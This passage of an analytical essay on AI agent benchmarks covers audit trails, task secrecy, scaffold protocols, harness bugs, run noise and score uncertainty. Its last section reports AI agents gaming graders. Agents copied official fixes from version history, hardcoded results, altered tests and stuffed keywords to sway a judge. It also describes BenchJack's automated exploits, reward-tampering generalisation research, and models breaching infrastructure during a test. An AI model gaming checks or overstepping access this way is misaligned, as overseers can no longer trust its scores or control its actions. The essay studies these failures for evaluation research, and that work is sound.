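OpenAI says that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, but doesn't describe a project that changed because of one. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing its review results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings in 2024 but, according to Ganhotra, did not release task-by-task results from either 2026 audit. Publishing those results would take little work and would let others recalculate scores without the broken tasks. However, developers could also use a public list of unstated requirements to pass the flawed tests.

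### What each remedy rewards and costs

Designers have several ways to make shortcuts less useful.

| Remedy | Work it rewards | Money | Openness | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret holdout | methods that carry over to unseen tasks | moderate, more if the operator licenses private code | low | good until the tasks leak |
| Freshly collected tasks | methods that keep working on new examples | continuing cost of collection and reruns | high, since old tasks can become public | weak unless old agents run again |
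| Privately written tasks | whatever skills the writers choose to test | high | usually low | good while the set stays fixed |
| Retention tests with a growing set of tools | keeping old abilities while using new tools | many repeated runs | can be high | good if the stages stay fixed |

At launch, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and 14.9% on its private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale attributes the drop to the difficulty of unfamiliar code, but the private projects may also be harder in other ways. The benchmark also has 858 held-out tasks, which would make a better comparison because they come from the same kind of project as the public ones, but Scale doesn't publish scores on them.

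By September 2026 the leading model on Scale's standard test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, according to Morph. Its private score was 16% lower than its public score, compared with 35% lower for GPT-5 earlier. If models had improved mostly by memorizing the public tasks, this proportional gap should have grown. The smaller gap is only weak evidence against memorization as the main cause, because the models and test conditions differed.

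Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The LessWrong audit was possible because anyone can read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, but nobody outside Scale can examine the private ones in the same way. Held-back tasks are hard to keep secret because testing a commercial model normally means sending them to the company that runs it.

Benchmarks can also keep collecting new tasks. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, records when each problem appeared, so researchers can test a model on problems published after its training data ends. A developer gains little from preparing for particular problems, but can still specialise in that type of problem.

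The main drawback is that scores from different months come from different tasks. If a benchmark collects 50 tasks a month, an agent that solves 60% on average will have a monthly score with a standard error of about 7 points, even if the difficulty stays the same. Running the older agents on the new tasks solves this problem, but at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per attempt, testing ten agents once on 500 new tasks would cost about $9,200.

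A program that collects new tasks every month from programmers' issues and tests will also collect the kinds of mistakes found in older tasks. OpenAI traces many of SWE-bench Pro's problems to the fact that programmers wrote the original issues and tests for their colleagues, often after long discussions, and not as self-contained exam questions.

### Paying people to write the tasks

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks for testing models. DeepSWE is already built this way. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch and never submitted to the projects they concern, and their hand-written graders check behaviour rather than a particular implementation. Its first results separated the leading models more clearly than SWE-bench Pro had, with GPT-5.5 scoring 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model. But by September 2026, the top three scores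 were within 2 points of each other.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more labor-intensive example from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The total is more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Cognition's researchers then reviewed every task.

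FrontierCode rewards work that SWE-bench does not measure. A patch must meet every requirement that a maintainer would insist on before accepting it. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. Other checks cover unnecessary changes and poor style. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

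Cognition does not plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks, although it lets model developers use the evaluation. It says FrontierCode has an 81% lower error rate than other benchmarks. Lu and colleagues describe this figure in one place as the reduction in wrong solutions accepted and in another as the reduction in all grading errors. Outsiders cannot check either version without the tasks.

Private material can also be too expensive to collect in large amounts. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built on code licensed from companies, with only ten tasks in areas such as billing and tax calculation. The leading agent, Fable 5.1 with the Claude Code scaffold, scored 38.8%, which corresponds to 31 successes in 80 attempts. The standard error is about 5 points if the tasks are equally hard, but about 15 points if the agent always solves some and never solves the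 others. A developer could not use this benchmark to detect a modest improvement.

Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to check. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI published no scores for competitors' models and did not describe how it had chosen or reviewed the tasks. Such a test may be useful inside the company, but outside researchers cannot work on it and buyers have little reason to trust the result.

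### Testing whether an agent keeps its abilities

Even hidden or new tasks usually test an agent at a single point in time, but companies keep adding tools to agents that are already in use. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can still do its old tasks after such additions. In the paper, "harness" means the tools, skills (written procedures) and specialist agents available to the agent being tested, which are parts of its scaffold.

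They took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam, and arranged them into 17 sequences of three to six stages. In each sequence, either the tools, the skills or the specialist agents increase from stage to stage, starting with those that the most tasks need. A task enters at the first stage where everything it requires is available:

entry stage = the latest release stage among the capabilities the task needs.

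For example, a task that needs two tools from stage 1 and one from stage 3 is added at stage 3. The agent faces it again at every later stage, with the same instructions but more tools to choose from. Retention is the relative change in performance on these older tasks. If an agent solved 50% of them at first and 40% later, its retention is -20%.

In the main test, the agent starts fresh at every stage and keeps no memory, so any systematic loss comes from having more options to choose from. Ke and colleagues report losses of 12.1% as the number of tools grew, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for specialist agents. The project's website, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, instead gives the largest loss as 34.7%, on the tasks from Agents' Last Exam with specialist agents. In that setting, the agent Codex solved only 4.2% of 63 tasks, or fewer than three on average, so a large percentage loss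 may amount to one or two tasks.

Extra tools can also help. On the 454 tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simple GPT-5 agent solved 26.0% with only the tools each task needed. With every tool released so far, it solved 30.2% but used 2.8 times as many tokens. Reporting only the average would show an improvement and hide the losses on older tasks.

Ke and colleagues also tested agents that learn from earlier stages. MemToolAgent, which remembers how it used tools, raised the success rate on the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks to 38.6%, but scored 10.1% on the Agents' Last Exam tasks, compared with 12.2% for an agent without memory. GEPA, which rewrites an agent's prompt using feedback, improved performance on older Agents' Last Exam tasks as new tools arrived, but its adaptation score on newly introduced tasks fell to −28.5%. Judging agents only on retention would therefore give developers a reason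 to choose GEPA despite its poor adaptation to new tasks.

These tests require many runs. If each of T stages introduces n tasks and the agent repeats all earlier ones, the total number of attempts is

n × (1 + 2 + … + T) = n × T(T + 1)/2.

Testing across five stages of 20 tasks each takes 300 attempts, compared with 100 for a single test at the end. Learning between stages adds more runs.

EvoHarnessBench doesn't protect against contamination, because it reuses tasks from existing benchmarks. It would also miss a weakness like the one Kapoor and colleagues found in STeP, whose policies would fail if a website changed its URLs, because it adds tools but never changes or removes them. Testing for this weakness would require changing tools that the agent already uses, and keeping the changes secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

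## Who controls the scaffold and the run conditions

A benchmark that fixes the scaffold rewards only better models, while one that leaves it open also rewards work on the software around them. SWE-bench has a leaderboard of each kind. Comparisons on a fixed scaffold used to be rare. When Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), they found that only two already had results for the same scaffold run with four or more of the models they planned to test.

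### ARC-AGI-3 under two protocols

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, initially tested every model in a deliberately plain scaffold.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the benchmark's scaffold understated what OpenAI's models could do. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to make sense of the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with a scaffold that kept the reasoning and summarised old material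 instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

This is good evidence that a common setup can hide a large part of a model's ability. But OpenAI tested only its own model, so the experiment doesn't show whether its rivals would have gained as much. ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also describes a disagreement over whether the official setup was neutral, since it may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

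ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result, each using a different scaffold. Under its testing policy, the "Standard harness" gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter harness" lets a model use its provider's own methods for managing context, including stored reasoning that outsiders can't read. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

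The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
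| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With reasoning switched off, the model scored 34 points higher in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. Reasoning effort changed the standard score by 45 points and the adapter score by only 3, so researchers studying its effect would reach very different conclusions depending on which setup they used. Oddly, the standard score was higher with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which carry over from turn to turn, but ARC Prize doesn't discuss this.

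OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the higher score, 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both this score and the official standard score of 62.7% on the same day. Comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would credit the new model with a gain that comes partly from the setup. The increase between the two models' official standard scores, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

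*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for several newer models as of early December. The table also includes a result for an older model, Claude Opus 5, from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted or custom setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
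| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when both use the same interface, so the 100% alone does not show a buyer that OpenAI has the best model for these games. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so it is unclear which model would score higher if each had its own provider's features. The Opus 5 figure comes from a vendor promoting its scaffold, and if the vendor used the public games, it could have studied them beforehand.

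In the right-hand column, four models with very different standard scores are within 2.5 points of each other. A better model can hardly score higher there, although a developer could still make the runs cheaper. Developers can still raise scores on the standard setup, for example by training a model to write better notes for itself. That skill is useful, but less so in products that keep the model's reasoning.

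### Free scaffolds on fixed hardware

The 2026 ARC Prize contest on Kaggle used a third protocol. Entrants could build any scaffold and train any model, but their system had to run offline within limits on hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours.

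Much of the work went into fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto that card. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored most of the remaining weights at three bits each, and retrained the model to recover the lost performance. A smaller model drafted text to speed up the main one. The scaffold had the agent test its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Some entries also used weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

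ARC Prize's other two protocols would not reward compressing a model, because the company that sells access to the model supplies the hardware. The contest also let outsiders compete, and Faisal counts 8,466 teams across its two tracks.

### Specialised and general scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues used HAL to compare scaffolds written for one benchmark with a general scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. With the same models, the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 1 about 0.6% of the time. The specialised scaffold's advantage is therefore fairly clear on SWE-bench Verified but uncertain on CORE-Bench Hard. These percentages treat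 the runs as independent, which overstates the evidence because several runs use the same model at different reasoning settings.

A fixed scaffold can also favour one company's models. On the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. Making either scaffold the standard would move one company's models up the ranking. An operator could run both and report each model's better score, but that would cost twice as much and give every model two chances at a lucky score.

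A scaffold's instructions sometimes contradict the benchmark's. AssistantBench requires agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but one scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then used the answer field to explain why they were abstaining, which lowered their scores. A developer could fix this in minutes and gain points without improving the agent's ability to search.

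### Four errors in evaluation harnesses

HAL also ran its general scaffold, Generalist, on TAU-bench's airline tasks. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, compared Generalist with Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for that benchmark, on the 41 of 50 tasks whose solution uses the database. Across nine models, Generalist trailed by 13 points. That gap would have given a team a good reason to build a scaffold for the benchmark rather than a general one.

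Most of that gap came from the evaluation harness. TAU-bench grades a conversation only after the agent calls an ending tool, such as a transfer to human staff, or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist usually sent one closing message and exited. The customer seldom replied with the stop signal, and without it the grader didn't run and the harness recorded a failure. The harness graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's.

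Liu graded the rest from HAL's saved logs, without running any agent again. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% overall, and the gap on the nine shared models became a tie. Four of them show how uneven the change was:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist as published | Generalist fully graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
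| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

Most of the correction comes from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass them too. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. The tie therefore shows that the scaffolds do equally well under the benchmark's rule, but not that they serve customers equally well. Liu's result also doesn't change HAL's comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench. To warn readers when many attempts go ungraded, Liu proposes reporting every score with the share of attempts that reached the grader, which here would have read "30%, with 51% graded".

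The second error affects HAL's costs. When an agent calls a model through an intermediate software library, both the library and the provider's client may log the call, and HAL added the two together. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 showed exactly double the true token count and 46 showed the correct count. One run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99. Because the doubling depends on the scaffold and the provider, it can change the ranking by cost and move agents on or off the Pareto frontier. On SciCode, runs without tools have correct costs, while most others are listed at about twice their true cost. The 64-fold cost difference between o4-mini without tools and o3 with tools, given earlier, may therefore be about 32-fold. HAL's finding that Generalist was cheaper than specialised scaffolds in 20 of 24 comparisons also needs rechecking. Liu recommends counting each call once and publishing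 the ratio between the two totals, because a ratio of exactly 2 is easy to recognise as a bug.

HAL's logs also contain actions that the agents never took. TAU-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the agent's environment to compute the correct database state, and this adds the solution's steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record shows the complete correct sequence. An agent trained on these logs would be trained partly on the reference solutions. Labelling each action with whether the agent or the grader performed it would prevent this.

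The fourth error arises when an operator regrades old attempts with newer grading code. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench:

- For banking tasks, the operators announced a correct fix and published scores from before and after. It still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- For airline tasks, a release changed the success criteria of 14 of the 50 tasks without warning that scores were no longer comparable. Regrading four older files changed 77 of 800 verdicts and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.
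- For telecom tasks, the code misread the format of four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed a result as if nothing had gone wrong.

Liu proposes naming the grader's version beside every score and listing every verdict that a regrade changes. Corrections should also be in the downloadable archive, since people who copied the data earlier won't see a notice on a website.

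HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors in their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but by early November they had not recalculated the costs. The audit covers only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are. A bug in the audit also caused Liu's first report to miss 73 graded conversations, which a later correction added.

### Memory limits and other run conditions

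The computer that a benchmark runs on can change the ranking, even when the harness works as intended. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks and recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each one. Anthropic ran one Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, ranging from one that shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount to one with no cap.

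Going from the strictest resource limit to no limit raised the score by 6 points. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut technical failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but didn't reliably change the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent try approaches that had been impossible before.

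One task requires building a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which crashes if the memory limit is tight. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A tight limit therefore favors the second approach, while a looser one makes the first more likely to work. Both limits are reasonable, but a developer who doesn't know which one applies can't tell which approach to train.

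The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic's engineers have also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the service running the model slows down when busy, though they have not measured this. They suggest treating leads below 3 points with scepticism unless the setups are documented and matched. They put ordinary statistical uncertainty at 1 to 2 points, which is right only for a benchmark with thousands of attempts. For a 75% score on a single run of 500 tasks, the standard 95% confidence interval is nearly 4 points either way.

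The model can also change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that resellers may serve versions stored at different numerical precision. A simulated customer is usually a language model too, so replacing it could change what information the agent gets and when the conversation ends.

Several developers also leave out tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which makes scores more uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI dropped 23 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solved 358 of the remaining 477 would score 75%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve.

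### How uncertain a 50-task score is

An agent's score can vary between runs even under identical conditions. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation across runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

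Smaller benchmarks are less certain still. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks, so p = 0.6 and n = 50. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069,

and the 95% confidence interval is 60% ± 1.96 × 6.9 points, or about 46% to 74%. This interval describes how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, if the 50 are a fair sample of them.

Rerunning a 50-task test narrows the confidence interval more for some agents than for others. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task would, after ten runs, have an interval of about 4 points either way. An agent that always solves the same 30 tasks gets the same result on every run, so its interval stays at nearly 14 points either way, and only new tasks can narrow it. Treating its ten runs as 500 independent tasks would therefore be wrong.

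Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise if the results for each task are available. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first agent solves and c the number that only the second solves. Then

difference = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

If one agent solves 33 of 50 tasks and the other solves 27, with 10 tasks solved only by the first (b = 10) and 4 only by the second (c = 4), the difference is 12 points. The interval is about 14 points either way, or 19 if the two scores are treated as unrelated. In both cases, a 12-point lead on 50 tasks could be due to chance.

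A confidence interval would not have revealed the errors in HAL, and more attempts with Generalist would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### What developers should report

A useful report would include the number of runs, a confidence interval and the result for each task. Publishing random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, helps others repeat the training of a small model. It helps less with commercial models, because their providers can change them. For methods that involve training, a useful report would also include a learning curve, which shows the score after training on different amounts of data. A learning curve would have made the comparison between s3 and Search-R1 much easier to judge. It also lets readers credit a method that learns quickly, even if a rival catches up with more examples.

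Published results should describe the setup in as much detail as the score, including the scaffold's code, the exact model version, reasoning effort, time limits and any omitted tasks. Anthropic recommends stating two memory figures for each task: the amount guaranteed and the amount at which the system shuts the task down. It also recommends choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Developers should also run benchmarks they plan to publish at different times and on different days.

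These rules make it harder to gain points through an undisclosed setting, but they favour teams with money. One pass through ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra cost ARC Prize between $17,000 and $50,000, so requiring ten runs would exclude most universities. Operators could ask for repeated runs on cheap benchmarks and accept a single run with task-by-task results on expensive ones.

Benchmark operators also have to decide how much freedom to allow in the choice of scaffold and settings. Epoch AI notes that measuring the best current performance means testing products such as Claude Code, which makes results less reproducible. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use. That is sensible for a buyer if customers actually get the settings used in the test. Otherwise a company could build a special scaffold for each benchmark and report the result as the model's. Someone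 studying whether models themselves are improving still needs a fixed setup, and needs the operator to rerun older models whenever that setup changes.

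## Scores earned without doing the task

Even a fully documented setup can produce a misleading score if the grader accepts work that doesn't accomplish the task. Getting a high score or reward this way is called reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts reward hacking only if the agent takes an action such as altering the grading code or recovering hidden answers, and its commands show what it was trying to do. Reusing public code doesn't count. By this rule, a wrong patch that happens to pass weak tests isn't reward hacking, though it raises the score just as much.

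### How training finds a weak grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A shortcut that passes the grader gets the same reinforcement as a real solution. Suppose a model tries a shortcut in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and 45 of those pass. If the model solves the task in 60% of its other attempts, shortcuts make up only 7% of all passes. If it solves the task in only 1% of them, shortcuts make up 83%, and training mostly teaches the model to cheat. A weak grader therefore distorts training most on hard tasks, where developers have the most points to gain.

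Methods that leave the model unchanged have the same problem. A T2 search tool could learn to fetch pages that contain a benchmark's answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. Runs that exploited the evaluation scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis tasks, but the same instructions scored 68.1% in a cleaned environment without tools. Losing the tools may explain part of the drop. The program also found that a model acting as judge favoured certain keywords, so it had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them, which broke no rule but added nothing to the analysis.

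The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that agents in its production training also looked for answers through unintended routes, according to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek responded by restricting the agents' access to files and networks.

### What audits show is possible

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets two conditions for benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has done the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven failed on task validity and seven failed on outcome validity.

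| Benchmark | Kind of flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | a do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | agents can alter the tests | an agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | test inputs vary too little | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | loose text matching and an unvalidated model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
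| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

An agent that does nothing beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passed tasks in which an agent should refuse the customer's request, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken, so this fault could lower an agent's score on the Chrome tasks by at most 28 percentage points.

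In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of audit. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

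In the May 2026 audit, BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw could be enough to break every task. Exploits most often succeeded because the agent and grader shared an environment or because the grader relied on output the agent could change.

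BenchJack shows what a determined attacker could achieve after studying the grading code. Attackers who have only the task description are in a weaker position. In an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, cited by Luo and colleagues, they could exploit 16%. Neither figure is an estimate of how much cheating there is in published scores.

### What reported scores contain

Researchers have to read agents' logs to find out what the agents did. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues examined 1,634 logs from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench using Docent, a tool that uses language models to search logs for specified behaviour. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the reference answer online, either in a research paper or on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of searching. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote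 plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This check shows whether the flags were right but not how many cases Docent missed, so eight is the minimum number of looked-up answers.

The rate of cheating depends on the benchmark as well as the model. According to Luo and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on HCAST, another set of tasks. One possible reason is that RE-Bench lets agents see the scoring function.

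Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, reviewed 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if they could tell from the log how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating had affected its grade or was meant to. The table gives their results for SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
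|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of the violations involved reading the official fix in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13%.

The percentages overstate how often models cheated in a single attempt, because one violation in any passing attempt counts against the whole task. If a model cheats in 20% of its attempts and passes a task five times, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The comparison covers only tasks that every model passed, and the models did not all have the same access to the internet and version histories. The table therefore doesn't show what share of a published score is false, or that newer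 models are inherently less likely to cheat.

A developer who trains a model to stop cheating can see its score fall, and on a leaderboard without log review the model would look worse. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had violations on 71, so GPT-6 Astra probably solved many of those 71 without cheating.

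Cheating contributed to at least one published score. Wang and colleagues report that the model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Excluding those answers would lower its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

A benchmark can also be vulnerable without anyone exploiting it. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes weaknesses in all four agent benchmarks on which it reports scores. Poolside removed leaked histories from its copies of the benchmarks, reviewed its runs and found no significant reward hacking. The company was reviewing its own models, but the repairs make its scores easier to trust.

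### Are tests harder to game than judges?

Jiang and colleagues warn that rewarding only final answers can teach an agent to reach the right answer for the wrong reason. They also acknowledge that agents can game execution metrics, for instance by writing tests that always pass. So although they call the results of tool calls "grounded" and "causal", running code may not be a safer basis for a reward than asking a model to judge an answer.

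The audits give little support to a general ranking of grading methods by security. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on all eight of the benchmarks it examined that grade with tests or scripts, so execution-based grading doesn't make a benchmark secure. Only WebArena is listed as using a model judge, and its main flaws were accessible answers and weak text matching, so BenchJack's results don't show whether model judges are more or less secure than tests or scripts.

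Judges also make mistakes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the checklist research, reports that a WebArena grader accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Persuasive wording can sway a judge but has no effect on a test that runs code. However, an agent can still pass such a test without doing the task if it can change the test or copy the official solution. A proof checker is harder to game than either a judge or a test, provided the agent can't alter the checker or the statement to be proved, but it requires a formal specification, which few agent tasks have.

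### Whether cheating spreads

If training rewards small shortcuts, a model might learn to cheat more generally. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment on this by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in a series of environments where they could game their reward, first through simple exploits and then through more sophisticated ones. They then tested whether the models would rewrite the code that computed their own reward, which the training had not taught them to do.

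Denison and colleagues found that some models trained in environments they could exploit went on to exploit new ones, though in fewer than 1% of cases. They then trained the models not to exploit the earlier environments, and separately tried training them to be harmless. Neither kind of training removed the behaviour completely.

This is evidence that one kind of cheating can lead to a more serious kind. It doesn't show that cheating on a benchmark makes a model dishonest with users, and the researchers designed the environments to teach exploitation. But even a low rate of cheating can matter in training. At a rate of 0.1%, the 256,000 training examples that Search-R1 processed would include about 256 cases, and training would reinforce each one that earned a high reward.

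Attempts to cheat can also do harm outside a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Repairing the benchmark

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a coding agent could repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack found new ones when it searched again, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

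Three rounds of repairs on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which had better basic designs, reduced the exploitable share to below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but a more capable attacker might. Benchmarks that run the agent and grader in the same process need a new design, because the agent can get around most patches.

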